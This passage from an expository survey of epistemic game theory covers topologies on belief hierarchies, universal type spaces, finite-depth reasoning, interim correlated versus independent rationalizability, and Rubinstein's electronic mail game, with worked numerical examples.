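The usual topology on hierarchies, the product topology, compares them order by order. A sequence of types converges to a type t if, for each k, the kth-order beliefs of the types in the sequence converge to the kth-order belief of t. At each order, distributions converge if the expected value of every bounded continuous function converges, so moving probability a short distance counts as a small change. A player who is certain that the other player gives θ = 1 probability 0.801 is close to one who is certain that the other gives it 0.8, although they are certain of different things.

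Suppose the signals are right with probability 0.8 + 1/n instead of 0.8. As n grows, the optimist's first-order belief approaches 0.8, and the cells of the second-order table approach 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.16. The other player's possible beliefs also approach those in the original table. Beliefs at every higher order converge in the same way, so the optimists' hierarchies in these models converge to h₁.

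Dekel and colleagues give a distance that produces this topology. They multiply the distance between two types' kth-order beliefs by βᵏ, where β is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and sum over all k. The distance at each order is at most 1, so with β = 1/2, two types that agree on their first hundred orders of beliefs are at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰ apart, however much they disagree at higher orders.

Mertens and Zamir proved that finite types are dense in this topology. They saw this as justifying the common practice of assuming finitely many states of the world, even though the universal type space and most of its belief-closed subsets are infinite.

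When there are two payoff states, we can see why finite types are dense by building a collection of types that approximates the first three orders of any type's beliefs. We start with a dummy type for each player, which is certain that θ is 0 and that the other player is a dummy. We then add types that are certain of facing a dummy but whose probabilities for θ = 1 form a fine grid: 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. Any first-order belief is close to that of one of these types. Next we add types with beliefs about θ and the other player's grid types, again with finely spaced probabilities. With a fine enough grid, these come close to any second-order belief, and another layer built in the same way comes close to any third-order belief. The collection is finite, and no type in it considers any type outside it possible.

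From the fourth order on, the imitation can be arbitrarily bad, because every chain of beliefs ends with the dummies. It still counts as good in the product topology, since one can always add more layers. Barton Lipman proved in 2003 that finite types that come from a common prior are also dense. Dekel and colleagues note that finite types, though dense, are a small set in the topological sense, like the fractions among the real numbers.

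### Universal types without a topology

A probability distribution needs only a measurable space, which is a set with a list of the events that can have a probability. It doesn't require a notion of distance or convergence. The proofs used compactness and Polishness to ensure that a coherent hierarchy yields a countably additive belief about the other player's whole hierarchy. Countable additivity implies that if a sequence of events shrinks to nothing, their probabilities shrink to zero. A coherent hierarchy gives a probability to every event that involves finitely many orders of belief, but coherence alone does not guarantee countable additivity.

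Heifetz and Samet (1999), in *Coherent beliefs are not always types*, constructed a case in which the property fails. They started from an example that Andersen and Jessen published in 1948. It uses a sequence of sets of numbers between 0 and 1, each contained in the one before, with no number that belongs to all of them. The sets are so irregular that any measurable set containing one of them has length 1. The number x₁ must come from the first set, x₂ from the second, and so on, and for every n the first n numbers must be equal with probability one. Each of these requirements can be met, because the common value only has to lie in the nth set. The events "the first n numbers are equal" therefore each have probability one, but no sequence belongs to all of them, because the common value would have to lie in every set.

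Heifetz and Samet then translated the example into beliefs. They took the product of all the sets as the set of payoff states and encoded each sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … as a state and a hierarchy for Ann. The true state is s₀, Ann is certain that it is s₁, she is certain that Bob is certain that it is s₂, and so on. Bob's hierarchy consists of beliefs about such sequences. His beliefs are coherent, because each order agrees with the one before. But no countably additive distribution over θ and Ann's full hierarchy agrees with every order, so no type in any type space has these beliefs.

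So in this setting the set of all coherent hierarchies may not be a type space. A companion paper, *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs* (Heifetz and Samet, 1998), proves that a universal type space still exists. Heifetz and Samet collected the hierarchies of all the types in all type spaces, instead of starting with every coherent hierarchy and looking for a belief to match. Each hierarchy they collected takes a countably additive belief from the type space it came from, and if it occurs in two type spaces, both give the same belief. The collection is universal in the sense that every type space maps into it in exactly one way that preserves the payoff states and everyone's beliefs.

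The 1999 paper also describes how to reach this space from the set of coherent hierarchies. The procedure first discards every hierarchy that has no countably additive extension, then repeatedly discards those whose extension does not put all its weight on the hierarchies that remain. This resembles the passage from T¹ to T*, except that it may have to continue beyond the first infinite sequence of steps.

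In *Every hierarchy of beliefs is a type*, Pintér (2008) argues that the universal type space contains every coherent hierarchy, even without a topology. He denies that this contradicts the 1999 result, because he thinks Bob's hierarchy depends on an event that has no probability in his own space of beliefs. But he tests a simplified example in which every number between 0 and 1 is a possible state. Heifetz and Samet had noted that the mathematical example does not carry over directly to beliefs, since the payoff states determine which beliefs exist at every order, so they used the product of all the sets as their state space.

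Pintér also alleges a flaw in how they rearrange the factors of that product. This objection looks weak, because rearranging the factors changes no probabilities as long as one keeps track of the order. His definition of a hierarchy appears to be equivalent to theirs, in which case the two results conflict, and the 1999 example is the more convincing. The dispute does not affect the existence of a universal type space, which Pintér accepts. It also does not matter when there are finitely many payoff states, since Dekel and colleagues note that the constructions with and without a topology then give the same space.

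Heifetz and Samet proved, however, that no universal space exists if players either know or do not know each fact, instead of assigning it a probability. The 1998 proof requires that, as the statements in a sequence get weaker and weaker, their probabilities approach the probability that at least one of them is true. Knowledge has no such continuity, because a person can know that at least one statement in the sequence is true without knowing any particular one.

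### Players who stop reasoning

All these spaces give every player beliefs of every order. Heifetz and Kets (2012), in *All Types Naive and Canny*, report the objection that people do not think endlessly and often barely think at all, which fits experiments on beauty contests and some auctions. A defender of Harsanyi's approach can reply that nobody has to think through every order. An optimist who knows how accurate the signals are can work out her beliefs of any order that matters, just as someone can know how to multiply without having done every multiplication. But this reply does not cover a player who has no beliefs beyond some order.

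Kets (2014), in *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information*, models such players by restricting the events to which they can assign a probability. In one of her examples, θ is high or low, and Ann and Bob each have four types. Two of Bob's types, b₁ and b₂, are certain that θ is high, but b₁ is certain that Ann agrees and b₂ is certain that she thinks θ is low. The other two are certain that θ is low and also differ in what they think Ann believes. Ann can assign a probability to the pair {b₁, b₂} but not to either type on its own. She therefore has a belief about whether Bob thinks θ is high but none about what Bob thinks she believes, so her depth of reasoning is 2.

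Representing Ann by an ordinary type and ignoring her higher-order beliefs can give the wrong predictions. Suppose b₁ and b₂ choose different actions. An ordinary type of Ann can assign probabilities to the two possibilities, but Ann herself has no such probabilities, so she cannot calculate her expected payoff or choose a best response. Kets proves that for any type space with finite-depth players and any Harsanyi type space, some game has an equilibrium in the Harsanyi space with no counterpart among the finite-depth players. The standard model may therefore predict too many equilibria, although one can choose a Harsanyi space that includes every equilibrium of the finite-depth players. The same holds for rationalizability.

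Kets (2021), in *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty*, asks how much of Mertens and Zamir's result holds when players' reasoning is bounded. Kets defines depth in steps because the definition could otherwise be circular: which of Bob's types Ann can tell apart depends on what those types believe, which depends in turn on which of Ann's types Bob can tell apart. The first description treats all types of a player as the same. The next separates types whose beliefs differ under the first, and so on. Each description of finite depth therefore depends only on coarser ones.

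With this definition, every type generates a belief hierarchy of some depth, finite or infinite, and each such hierarchy comes from some type. But no type space contains all the others, so a researcher who wants to know which actions are rationalizable in each situation has to consider all type spaces instead of one large space.

Heifetz and Kets recover a universal space by restricting what finite-depth players can think about. In their model, a type of depth k has beliefs only about θ and types of lower depth, down to a type with no beliefs at all. Types of infinite depth can have beliefs about types of every depth. For example, a player of infinite depth in the beauty contest can work out that 0 is the only rationalizable number but doubt that everyone else will. Mertens and Zamir's space is a belief-closed subset of this one and consists of the types with common certainty that everyone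 reasons to infinite depth.

Heifetz and Kets include, at every order, both the hierarchies that stop there and those that continue. They do this because adding only the finite hierarchies to Mertens and Zamir's space would leave out, for example, an infinite-depth player who assigns probability 1/2ᵏ to facing an opponent of depth k.

Their restriction excludes Kets's Ann and Bob, who both have depth 2 and can think about each other. It also rules out common certainty of any informative fact among finite-depth players, which Kets's model allows. Kets's framework is therefore more general, and better suited to players who share a convention without analysing it at length. Heifetz and Kets's framework is closer to the models experimenters use, in which players think that others reason less than they do. It also makes small doubts about other people's reasoning easy to study.

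Heifetz and Kets apply their model to "global games", in which players want to coordinate but each has slightly inaccurate information about θ. In the standard analysis, higher-order beliefs leave only one rationalizable action. But both actions are rationalizable if players think that others think, and so on up to some order, that someone might reason only to finite depth. This holds even if every player in fact reasons to infinite depth.

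## Two descriptions of the same beliefs that allow different play

The universal type space contains each belief hierarchy exactly once, so replacing a type space with the matching part of the universal one merges any redundant types. Merging them leaves every hierarchy unchanged but can change which actions are rationalizable. Two types with identical hierarchies are at distance zero in the product topology, yet they may have different rationalizable actions. This is a problem for anyone who wants to call two types close when they behave alike.

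### Guessing the state

*Interim correlated rationalizability* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris, 2007) illustrates the problem with a two-player game. The payoff state is θ or θ′, and there is common certainty that both players consider the two states equally likely. Player 2 chooses L or R and always gets 0. Player 1 chooses either D, which pays 3/5 for certain, or U, which pays 1 if player 2 chooses L in state θ or R in state θ′, and 0 otherwise.

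The simplest type space for this situation has one type for each player. Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to choose L with probability q, whichever state holds. Then the expected payoff from U is q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2 for every q. This is less than 3/5, so U is never a best response.

Now suppose each player also sees a private coin, so that each has two types, H and T. Chance draws the state and both types from this distribution:

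| | θ, player 2 is H | θ, player 2 is T | θ′, player 2 is H | θ′, player 2 is T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 is H** | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| **Player 1 is T** | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/12 |

Every type of either player still gives each state probability 1/2, and everyone is certain of this, so all the types have the same hierarchy as in the one-type space. But suppose type H of player 1 expects player 2 to choose L if player 2's type is H and R if it is T. These choices are rational because player 2 is indifferent. Dividing the first row by its total of 1/2 shows that type H of player 1 gives probability 1/3 to state θ with L and 1/3 to state θ′ with R. U is now worth 2/3 to this type, which is more than 3/5. Type T of player 1 can justify U in the same way by expecting type H of player 2 to choose R and type T to choose L.

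Neither coin alone gives any information about the state, but the two together do. θ has probability 2/3 if they match and 1/3 if they differ. When player 2 acts on one coin, player 1, who knows the other, can therefore expect the action to be correlated with the state. The hierarchy does not reflect this correlation. It would be the same if matching coins meant θ with probability 0.55, although U would then be worth at most 0.55 and D would be the only rationalizable action.

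Not all redundant types have this effect. If both players saw the same coin toss, unrelated to the state, the two states would still be equally likely after heads and after tails, so U would still be worth 1/2.

*Hierarchies of belief and interim rationalizability* (Ely and Pęski, 2006) describes a game in which the same change makes a bigger difference. Each player chooses a, b or a safe action c, which gives 0. In one state, players who choose a or b get 1 each if their choices match and −10 each if they differ. In the other state, these two payoffs are swapped. In both states, anyone who chooses a or b while the other player chooses c gets −10. In the two-type space, the players' coins match in the first state and differ in the second, so if each plays a on heads and b on tails, they always get 1 each. In the one-type space, a and b each have an expected payoff of at most (1 − 10)/2 =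 −4.5, so c is the only rationalizable action.

Ely and Pęski also give a game with an action b that is not rationalizable for any type in the universal type space, if players treat the other's choice as independent of the state given the other's type. A player's best response is b only if she believes that the two states are equally likely and that the other player will certainly choose b in one and a different action, b′, in the other. The same holds for the other player, so b can survive only if the players have common certainty that the states are equally likely. Each player has exactly one type with this belief in the universal type space, and under independence a single type's choice cannot vary with the state. But b is part of an equilibrium in the two-type space, so under independence Mertens and Zamir's space excludes some behaviour that ordinary type spaces allow.

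### Letting forecasts depend on the state

Dekel and colleagues respond by dropping independence. They define interim correlated rationalizability, or ICR, by repeated deletion for each type. For two players, begin with R₀(tᵢ) = Aᵢ, the set of all of player i's actions. An action aᵢ belongs to Rₖ₊₁(tᵢ) if there is a forecast ν, a probability distribution over the other player's type tⱼ, the state θ and the other player's action aⱼ, that meets three conditions:

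1. ν gives positive probability only to actions that have survived so far: if ν[tⱼ, θ, aⱼ] > 0, then aⱼ is in Rₖ(tⱼ).
2. aᵢ is a best response to ν: it maximises Σ ν[tⱼ, θ, aⱼ] · uᵢ(aᵢ, aⱼ, θ), summed over all tⱼ, θ and aⱼ.
3. ν agrees with the type's own beliefs: for each tⱼ and θ, the sum of ν[tⱼ, θ, aⱼ] over all aⱼ equals πᵢ(tᵢ)[tⱼ, θ].

The ICR actions of tᵢ are those in every Rₖ(tᵢ). Dekel and colleagues measure distances between types using a version of ICR that allows ε-best responses in the second condition.

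Interim independent rationalizability, or IIR, adds a requirement to the third condition. The forecast must have the form

ν[tⱼ, θ, aⱼ] = πᵢ(tᵢ)[tⱼ, θ] · σⱼ(tⱼ)[aⱼ],

where σⱼ(tⱼ) is a probability distribution over actions that depends only on the other player's type. ICR lets this distribution depend on θ as well. In the guessing game, player 1 may therefore forecast L in state θ and R in state θ′, even when player 2 has only one type. U is then worth 1. D is a best response to the forecast that player 2 always chooses L, so both actions are ICR in both type spaces.

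"Interim" refers to the time after players have learned their types and before they act, when each type can have its own forecast. Battigalli, Di Tillio and colleagues (2008), in *Interactive Epistemology and Solution Concepts for Games with Asymmetric Information*, give an example with two states. Ann knows the state, and Bob considers the two equally likely. Ann gets 4 for certain from m, 6 from u if Bob chooses l, and 6 from d if he chooses r. Bob gets 4 for certain from r. He gets 6 from l if Ann chooses u in the first state or d in the second, and 0 from l otherwise.

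Action u is a best response for Ann only if she gives r a probability of at most one third, and d only if she gives it at least two thirds. If she has to make one forecast before learning the state, she cannot plan u for one state and d for the other. Bob can then expect at most 3 from l, so he does not choose it. If each type of Ann makes her own forecast, every action survives. Battigalli and colleagues find this difference disturbing, because maximising expected payoff before learning the state and maximising it afterwards should be equivalent. Here too the discrepancy comes from an assumption of independence. They show that if players forecast before learning their types but may expect others' actions to be correlated with those types, the resulting form of rationalizability is equivalent to ICR.

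### Why the hierarchy is enough for ICR

Dekel and colleagues prove that two types with the same belief hierarchy have the same ICR actions in every game, even if they belong to different type spaces. In the first round, a forecast can combine the type's belief about θ with any action by the other player in each state, so which actions survive depends only on the type's first-order belief. In the second round, the type also needs a belief about which of the other player's actions survived. Those depend only on the other player's first-order belief, so a second-order belief is enough. Each further round uses one more order of belief.

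Gossner and Veiel (2026), in *Direct Representations for Interim Correlated Rationalizability*, define the deletion so that this is easier to see. In each round, a type's surviving actions depend only on its joint belief about the state and the others' sets of surviving actions.

The full proof shows how to carry a forecast from one type space to another. Suppose t and t* have the same hierarchy, the result holds for the first k rounds, and an action survives round k + 1 for t because of a forecast ν. The other player's types in both spaces can be grouped by their beliefs up to order k. For each group and each state, ν determines how often the group's members choose each action. In the new forecast, t* expects every type in the matching group to choose with those frequencies in that state.

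This new forecast uses only surviving actions, because all members of a group have the same surviving actions, and it agrees with t*'s beliefs by construction. Since t and t* give the same probability to every combination of a group and a state, the two forecasts give the same probability to every combination of an action and a state. Payoffs depend only on the actions and the state, so the action is a best response for t* too.

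In the guessing game, types H and T of player 2 form a single group. Player 1's type H forecasts that this group chooses L with probability 2/3 in state θ and 1/3 in state θ′. In the one-type space, the new forecast is therefore that player 2's single type makes a choice that varies with the state. The proof fails for IIR because IIR, unlike ICR, does not allow such a forecast.

The result holds for infinite type spaces too. Dekel and colleagues also prove that if an action is ICR for every type in a sequence that converges in the product topology, it is ICR for the limit. However, an action can be ICR for the limit without being ICR for any type in the sequence.

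According to *Strategic Type Spaces* (2026), the converse is also true: types with different hierarchies have different ICR actions in some game. This is easy to see when their first-order beliefs differ. Suppose one type gives state θ probability 0.6 and another 0.7. A bet that wins 0.35 in θ and loses 0.65 otherwise has an expected payoff of −0.05 for the first type and 0.05 for the second, so only the second accepts it.

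### What ICR assumes about the players

Dekel and colleagues also show that the ICR actions are exactly those that players can choose when there is common certainty that the players are rational and that the type space correctly describes their beliefs. To show this, they use a more detailed model in which a player's description includes an action as well as a type.

Conversely, every ICR action can occur under these assumptions. The proof uses a separate copy of each type for each of its ICR actions. Each copy chooses its action and holds a forecast that justifies it. The forecast involves only ICR actions, so it can be written as a belief about the other players' copies. Every copy is then rational, and everyone is certain of it.

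In the same construction, the copies form a larger type space with the same hierarchies, and their choices are a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of it. So every ICR action is an equilibrium action for some type with the same hierarchy. Conversely, repeated deletion never removes an equilibrium action, and types with the same hierarchy have the same ICR actions in every type space. A type's ICR actions are therefore exactly the actions that types with its hierarchy choose in some equilibrium of some type space. In the guessing game, for instance, the two-type space has an equilibrium in which player 1 chooses U on heads and D on tails, and player 2 chooses L on heads and R on tails.

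IIR also requires common certainty that each player considers the others' types sufficient to predict their behaviour, so that knowing the state would not improve the prediction. This is the hidden assumption Battigalli and colleagues were looking for when they asked why the set of rationalizable actions grows when a modeller adds redundant types. The added types loosen the assumption by giving player 1 more information about player 2 on which to base a prediction.

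### Keeping independence and enriching the hierarchy

Ely and Pęski keep independence and conclude that the ordinary hierarchy leaves out information players need. Under independence, a player forecasts an action for each of the other player's types. To evaluate a response to that action, the player needs to know how likely each state is given that type. They therefore replace beliefs about the state with beliefs about these conditional beliefs.

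A player's first-order belief is now a distribution over the beliefs about the state that the player would hold after learning the other's type. In the one-type space there is nothing to learn, so each player is certain that this conditional belief is 1/2. In the guessing game's two-type space, a player considers it equally likely that this belief will give θ probability 2/3 or 1/3. In Ely and Pęski's two-type space, the player expects to learn the state. The average is 1/2 in all three cases, and an ordinary first-order belief records only that average.

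A second-order belief concerns the player's own conditional belief together with the other player's new first-order belief, and higher orders follow in the same way. Ely and Pęski call the result a Δ-hierarchy. The construction is the same as Mertens and Zamir's, except that the basic uncertainty is about probability distributions over states instead of the states themselves. Types H and T have the same Δ-hierarchy, so some duplicates are still redundant in this richer description.

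Their main theorem is that two types have the same IIR actions in every two-player game if and only if they have the same Δ-hierarchy. The "only if" part shows that the new hierarchies contain no unnecessary detail, since any difference between two of them changes the IIR actions in at least one game.

One of their examples shows that types with nearly the same beliefs over types can have different rationalizable actions. Player i's type is a number tᵢ between −1 and 1. When tᵢ is not zero, the other player's type is equally likely to be tᵢ or −tᵢ, and comparing the signs reveals the state. Each such pair of types works like the two-type space, so all three actions in the coordination game are rationalizable. At tᵢ = 0 there are no signs to compare, and only c is rationalizable. The types' beliefs change continuously as tᵢ approaches zero, but two actions stop being rationalizable at zero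 itself. The Δ-hierarchies account for this, because nonzero types near zero still expect to learn the state for certain. The problem does not arise with ICR, since all these types have the same ordinary hierarchy and so the same three rationalizable actions.

Δ-hierarchies do not determine equilibrium play. When there is only one payoff state, all types have the same Δ-hierarchy, but extra types can still let players correlate their actions and reach new equilibria. With three or more players, independence could also mean several things, depending on whether a player may think that the others share a randomising device or have exchanged information. Ely and Pęski expect each meaning to need its own kind of hierarchy.

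### Correlation that nothing in the model explains

The main objection to ICR is that it lets players believe in correlations that have no apparent source. Dekel and colleagues themselves give an example. Two players each decide whether to bet on the state, which both consider equally likely to be θ or θ′. Betting costs 1. If both bet, the loser pays the winner 3; player 1 wins in θ and player 2 in θ′. After the cost of betting, the winner gets 2 and the loser −4. A player who bets alone gets −1.

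Suppose each player has one type and forecasts the other's action independently of the state. If the other player bets with probability q, the expected payoff from betting is q(2 − 4)/2 − (1 − q) = −1 for every q, so neither player bets. Under ICR, however, player 1 can forecast that player 2 will bet in θ and not in θ′. Betting then pays 2 in θ and −1 in θ′, or 1/2 on average. Player 2 can make the opposite forecast, so both may bet. Each then expects the other to bet only in the state where the other loses if both bet, even though neither player knows anything about the state.

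These forecasts also conflict with a common prior over the state and both players' actions. Whenever anyone bets, the two payoffs add up to less than zero, so players who shared such a prior could not both expect to gain. Since each player can guarantee 0 by not betting, nobody bets in an equilibrium of a type space with a common prior. The larger type spaces in which players bet in equilibrium therefore have no common prior, even though the players agree about the state.

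Dekel and colleagues reply that the correlation exists only in a player's beliefs and need not correspond to any real connection. Aumann had defended correlated beliefs about several opponents, like Charles's about Ann and Bob, and they extend his argument by treating nature as another player. They see no reason why player 1, who may not know what determines player 2's choice, must believe that choice is independent of the state. They also argue that a model describes only a small part of the world, so it is better to allow for outside sources of correlation in the theory of play than to list them all in the type space.

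Battigalli and colleagues suggest that such correlation might come from information players often have that does not affect payoffs but is related to something that does, such as a geological survey of land for sale. For the betting game, each player's information must not, on its own, change that player's belief about θ. Suppose player 2 has read a gauge without knowing whether its wiring is reversed, and player 1 knows the wiring but has not seen the reading. Neither knows anything about θ, but player 1 can reasonably expect player 2's choice to be correlated with it.

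A compromise would allow correlation among the other players' actions but not between those actions and the state. Dekel and colleagues object that adding a player whose action affects nobody could then change the predictions. If such a player joins the betting game and knows the state, player 1 can believe that player 2's choice is correlated with the third player's, and the third player's with the state, so betting becomes rationalizable again.

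The choice between ICR and IIR depends largely on whether the type space lists all the information the players have. If a fair coin will decide the state after both players have chosen, and everyone knows it, independence is very plausible and ICR permits bets that few people would defend. But if a modeller knows only what the players believe about θ and about each other's beliefs, IIR can exclude actions merely because the model omits a gauge or a survey. ICR avoids this error but makes weaker predictions. It is also better for comparing types across games, because it assigns one set of actions to each hierarchy. *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (2024) and *Incomplete Information Robustness* (2025) take a similar approach to equilibrium, leaving redundant types out of the model and putting the correlation into the definition of equilibrium.

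According to Dekel and colleagues, ICR and IIR give the same predictions in two-player games where each player knows their own payoffs, as in the entry game, and in games with strategic complementarities, where each player wants to do more of something when others do more. They also give the same predictions whenever ICR leaves a single outcome.

Independence is harder to formulate in games with very many players. *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* covers games in which no individual noticeably affects the total, such as a run on a currency by many small traders. Each player forecasts the state together with the distribution of actions in the population. The model does not include the correlation between individual players' beliefs, so Ely and Pęski's condition fits poorly, while ICR needs little change. With strategic complementarities, such a game has a largest and a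 smallest equilibrium, and all ICR actions lie between them. The equilibrium is therefore unique exactly when every player has only one ICR action for each belief they might hold.

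## The electronic mail game: nearly common knowledge and different behaviour

Types with the same belief hierarchy have the same ICR actions in every game, but Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) describes a game in which types with nearly the same hierarchy have different ICR actions. In that game, a player with common certainty that a joint risk is worth taking can rationally take it, while a player who shares only the first thousand orders of those beliefs, or even the first million, cannot.

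### Two computers that confirm every message

The game grew out of a puzzle in computer science. Two generals on separate hills will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will be defeated. They communicate by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. A general who sends word of an attack doesn't know whether it arrived until a confirmation comes back, and the other general doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and so on. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge*, proved that people cannot reach common knowledge through messages that may fail to arrive, and that they cannot act simultaneously without it. Generals who refuse to risk attacking alone will therefore never attack.

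Rubinstein replaced the messengers with computers and gave the players payoffs and probabilities, so that they could accept some risk. Two people are about to play one of two coordination games, and only the first knows which. In one of the games, the first player's computer automatically sends a message to the second player's computer, and the two computers keep confirming each other's messages until one gets lost. Each message has the same small probability of getting lost. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer sent and chooses an action. Neither can tell whether their computer's last message got lost or the reply to it did.

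A message eventually fails to arrive, so the players never reach common certainty of the game. But after a long exchange, both know which game it is, both know that both know, and so on for many orders. Rubinstein called this "almost common knowledge".

### The induction

Dekel and colleagues use a variant with simpler payoffs. As far as Lederman (2017) could tell in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, it first appeared in Morris's *Coordination, communication, and common knowledge* (2002). Each player either invests or does not. Not investing always pays 0. Investing pays 1 if the state is good and both players invest, and −2 otherwise. The variant removes an extra equilibrium of the original game, in which both players always take the risky action. That equilibrium exists because players who both take the risky action in the wrong state lose nothing in the original game.

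With probability δ, the players start with common certainty that the state is good. Call these types s∞ for the first player, the sender, and r∞ for the second, the receiver. Otherwise the state is bad with probability α. If it is good, the exchange begins, and each message gets lost with probability α. Let sₙ be the sender after sending n messages and rₙ the receiver after receiving n. Setting δ aside, the first few outcomes when α = 0.1 are:

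| | Bad state | Message 1 lost | Message 2 lost | Message 3 lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Types** | s₀, r₀ | s₁, r₀ | s₁, r₁ | s₂, r₁ |
| **Probability** | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.081 | 0.0729 |

The sender s₀ knows that the state is bad. Every other type considers exactly two neighbouring columns possible. The left one is more likely because it requires one fewer delivery. The two probabilities are in the ratio 1 to 1 − α, so the left column has probability 1/(2 − α), or about 0.53 when α = 0.1. For instance, a sender who has sent ten messages thinks it slightly more likely than not that the tenth never arrived.

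The deletion starts with s₀, who would lose 2 by investing. The receiver r₀ gives the bad state probability 1/(2 − α). Even if r₀ expects the sender to invest whenever the state is good, investing is worth only

(1 − α)/(2 − α) · 1 + 1/(2 − α) · (−2) = −(1 + α)/(2 − α),

which is about −0.58 when α = 0.1. So r₀ does not invest. Next comes s₁, who is certain that the state is good but gives probability 1/(2 − α) to facing r₀. Since r₀ does not invest, investing is again worth at most −0.58 to s₁. The receiver r₁ faces the same calculation with s₁ one step behind, then s₂ faces it with r₁, and so on through every finite number of messages.

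This is a contagion argument, in which a reason not to invest spreads from types who are unsure of the state to types who are certain of it. More reliable computers don't stop the spread, because the highest possible expected payoff from investing rises only to −0.5 as α falls towards zero, even though the bad state and lost messages both become very rare.

The deletion removes no actions for s∞ and r∞, because each can invest expecting the other to invest, or stay out expecting the other to stay out.

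### Beliefs that converge and behaviour that does not

The sender type s₁ is certain that the state is good but not that the receiver knows it. Type s₂ is also certain that the receiver knows it, and that the receiver knows the sender knows it. In general, sₙ has the same beliefs as s∞ up to order 2n − 1. After ten messages, the sender's type s₁₀ agrees with s∞ on the first nineteen orders. With weights that halve at each order, the product distance between them is at most 2⁻¹⁹, or about two millionths. At any given order, the beliefs of sₙ match those of s∞ for all large enough n, so sₙ converges to s∞ in the product topology.

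Their behaviour does not converge. With α = 0.1, investing is ε-rationalizable for each sₙ from s₁ onwards only if ε is at least 0.58. For any smaller ε, the same induction as before rules out investing. At that threshold, r₀ can invest, so all the later types can too. For s∞, investing is rationalizable even with ε = 0.

The rounds of deletion show why such a small distance matters so much. Deletion rules out investing for s₀ and r₀ in the first round, for s₁ in the second, for r₁ in the third and for s₁₀ in the twentieth. Each round uses one more order of belief, and s₁₀ first differs from s∞ at the twentieth order. The product topology gives that order almost no weight, but the deletion depends on it as much as on the first order.

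A jump in the other direction never happens. An action that is not rationalizable for the limit type is eliminated in some round, and that elimination depends on finitely many orders of belief. Types far enough along the sequence almost match the limit at those orders, so the action is eliminated for them too. Dekel and colleagues prove that types converge in the product topology exactly when the smallest ε that lets an action survive never jumps up at the limit, though it may jump down. A modeller who treats a long exchange of messages as common certainty will therefore include every action the players might take, but may also include some that they would not.

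### How much depends on the messages

Rubinstein found his own result paradoxical. Strzalecki (2014) recounts in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* that Rubinstein could not believe that players who had exchanged many messages would try to outguess each other and fail to coordinate. Lederman imagines two generals explaining to their queen that they weren't ready to attack after seventeen messages. In experiments, too, subjects often coordinate after only a few messages.

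Part of the strangeness comes from the automatic confirmations, which give the players more information but leave them worse off. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, consider a single message with no reply. With the payoffs above and α = 0.1, a sender who expects the receiver to invest on getting the message gains 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 on average by investing. The sender expects no confirmation, so learns nothing from its absence. In the electronic mail game, a missing confirmation raises the probability that the first message was lost from 0.1 to 0.53.

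The players would also do better if they could commit before the exchange. Suppose the sender promises to invest whenever the state is good, and the receiver promises to invest after getting at least one message. If we ignore δ, both invest with probability 0.81 and the sender invests alone with probability 0.09, so the sender expects 0.63 and the receiver 0.81. But a sender who gets no confirmation would want to break the promise, a receiver who foresees this would want to break theirs, and the induction begins again. Morris and Shin conclude that coordination fails only because the players choose after the exchange and each cares about their own losses.

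Changing the payoffs can also stop the contagion. If a failed investment lost 0.5 instead of 2, investing could be worth (0.9 − 0.5)/1.9, or about 0.21, even to r₀. Morris and Shin discuss a different change, in which a player who stays out while the other invests in the good state loses as much as the lone investor. Investing is then the better choice for anyone who is certain of the good state and thinks the other will invest with probability at least 0.4. Every such type in the exchange gives probability 0.47 to the other being a step ahead, so it will invest if it expects a partner one step ahead to invest, even if a partner one step behind would stay out. With these payoffs and a sufficiently likely good state, the players almost always coordinate in some equilibrium, whatever the system of messages. The discontinuity disappears in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's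 loss. According to *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (2021), the type spaces of the electronic mail game approach common certainty when compared by the values of such games.

These results make the game a poor guide to how often people fail to coordinate in practice, but the product topology still fails as a definition of closeness. If close types must behave similarly in every game, a topology is ruled out by a single game in which behaviour jumps between types that are arbitrarily close in it.

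Similar failures occur even when no messages are lost. In an example from Morris and Shin, messages arrive either instantly or after a short, fixed delay, and the players have no common clock. Say the delay is one second and the two cases are equally likely. In each second, the players gain 1 each if both are investing, and a player investing alone loses 2. Suppose the receiver plans to start investing y seconds after getting the message. Then, y seconds after sending it, the sender thinks the receiver is equally likely to start now or a second later. The sender would lose 0.5 on average over that second by starting now, and so waits until y + 1 seconds after sending. By the same reasoning, a receiver who expects the sender to start x seconds after sending waits until x seconds after receiving. An equilibrium in which they start would need x = y + 1 and y = x, which is impossible, so neither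 ever starts. Morris and Shin add that players who each observe the payoffs with a little noise, as in global games, face the same difficulty.

### When players choose what to send

Rubinstein noticed that limiting the number of messages restores coordination. De Jaegher (2007), in *Efficient Communication in the Electronic Mail Game*, derives the resulting equilibrium, in which each player takes the risk only after receiving every message they could have received. Whoever sends the last permitted message expects no reply, so silence does not alarm them. But a player who receives fewer messages than the maximum has the usual reason to hold back. With α = 0.1, the players coordinate in the good state with probability 0.9 if the limit is one message, but only about 0.35 if it is ten.

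In *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, Binmore and Samuelson (2001) let the players decide whether to communicate, at a cost. Their version has several equilibria. In one, the players ignore all messages, and in another a single message is enough. De Jaegher explains that there are also equilibria with long chains of confirmations, because a player who expects the other to insist on many confirmations has reason to insist on them too.

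He then drops the assumption that a reply proves receipt. People often say "OK" without hearing the question. Suppose a woman gets an "OK" to a message she never sent. A man who meant to stay at home would not have gone to the trouble of sending it, so she should conclude that he hopes to meet her and is likely to turn up. If players draw this conclusion, they stop punishing false confirmations, and long chains of confirmations are no longer stable. Only equilibria with at most one confirmation pass the usual tests of whether players respond reasonably to unexpected messages.

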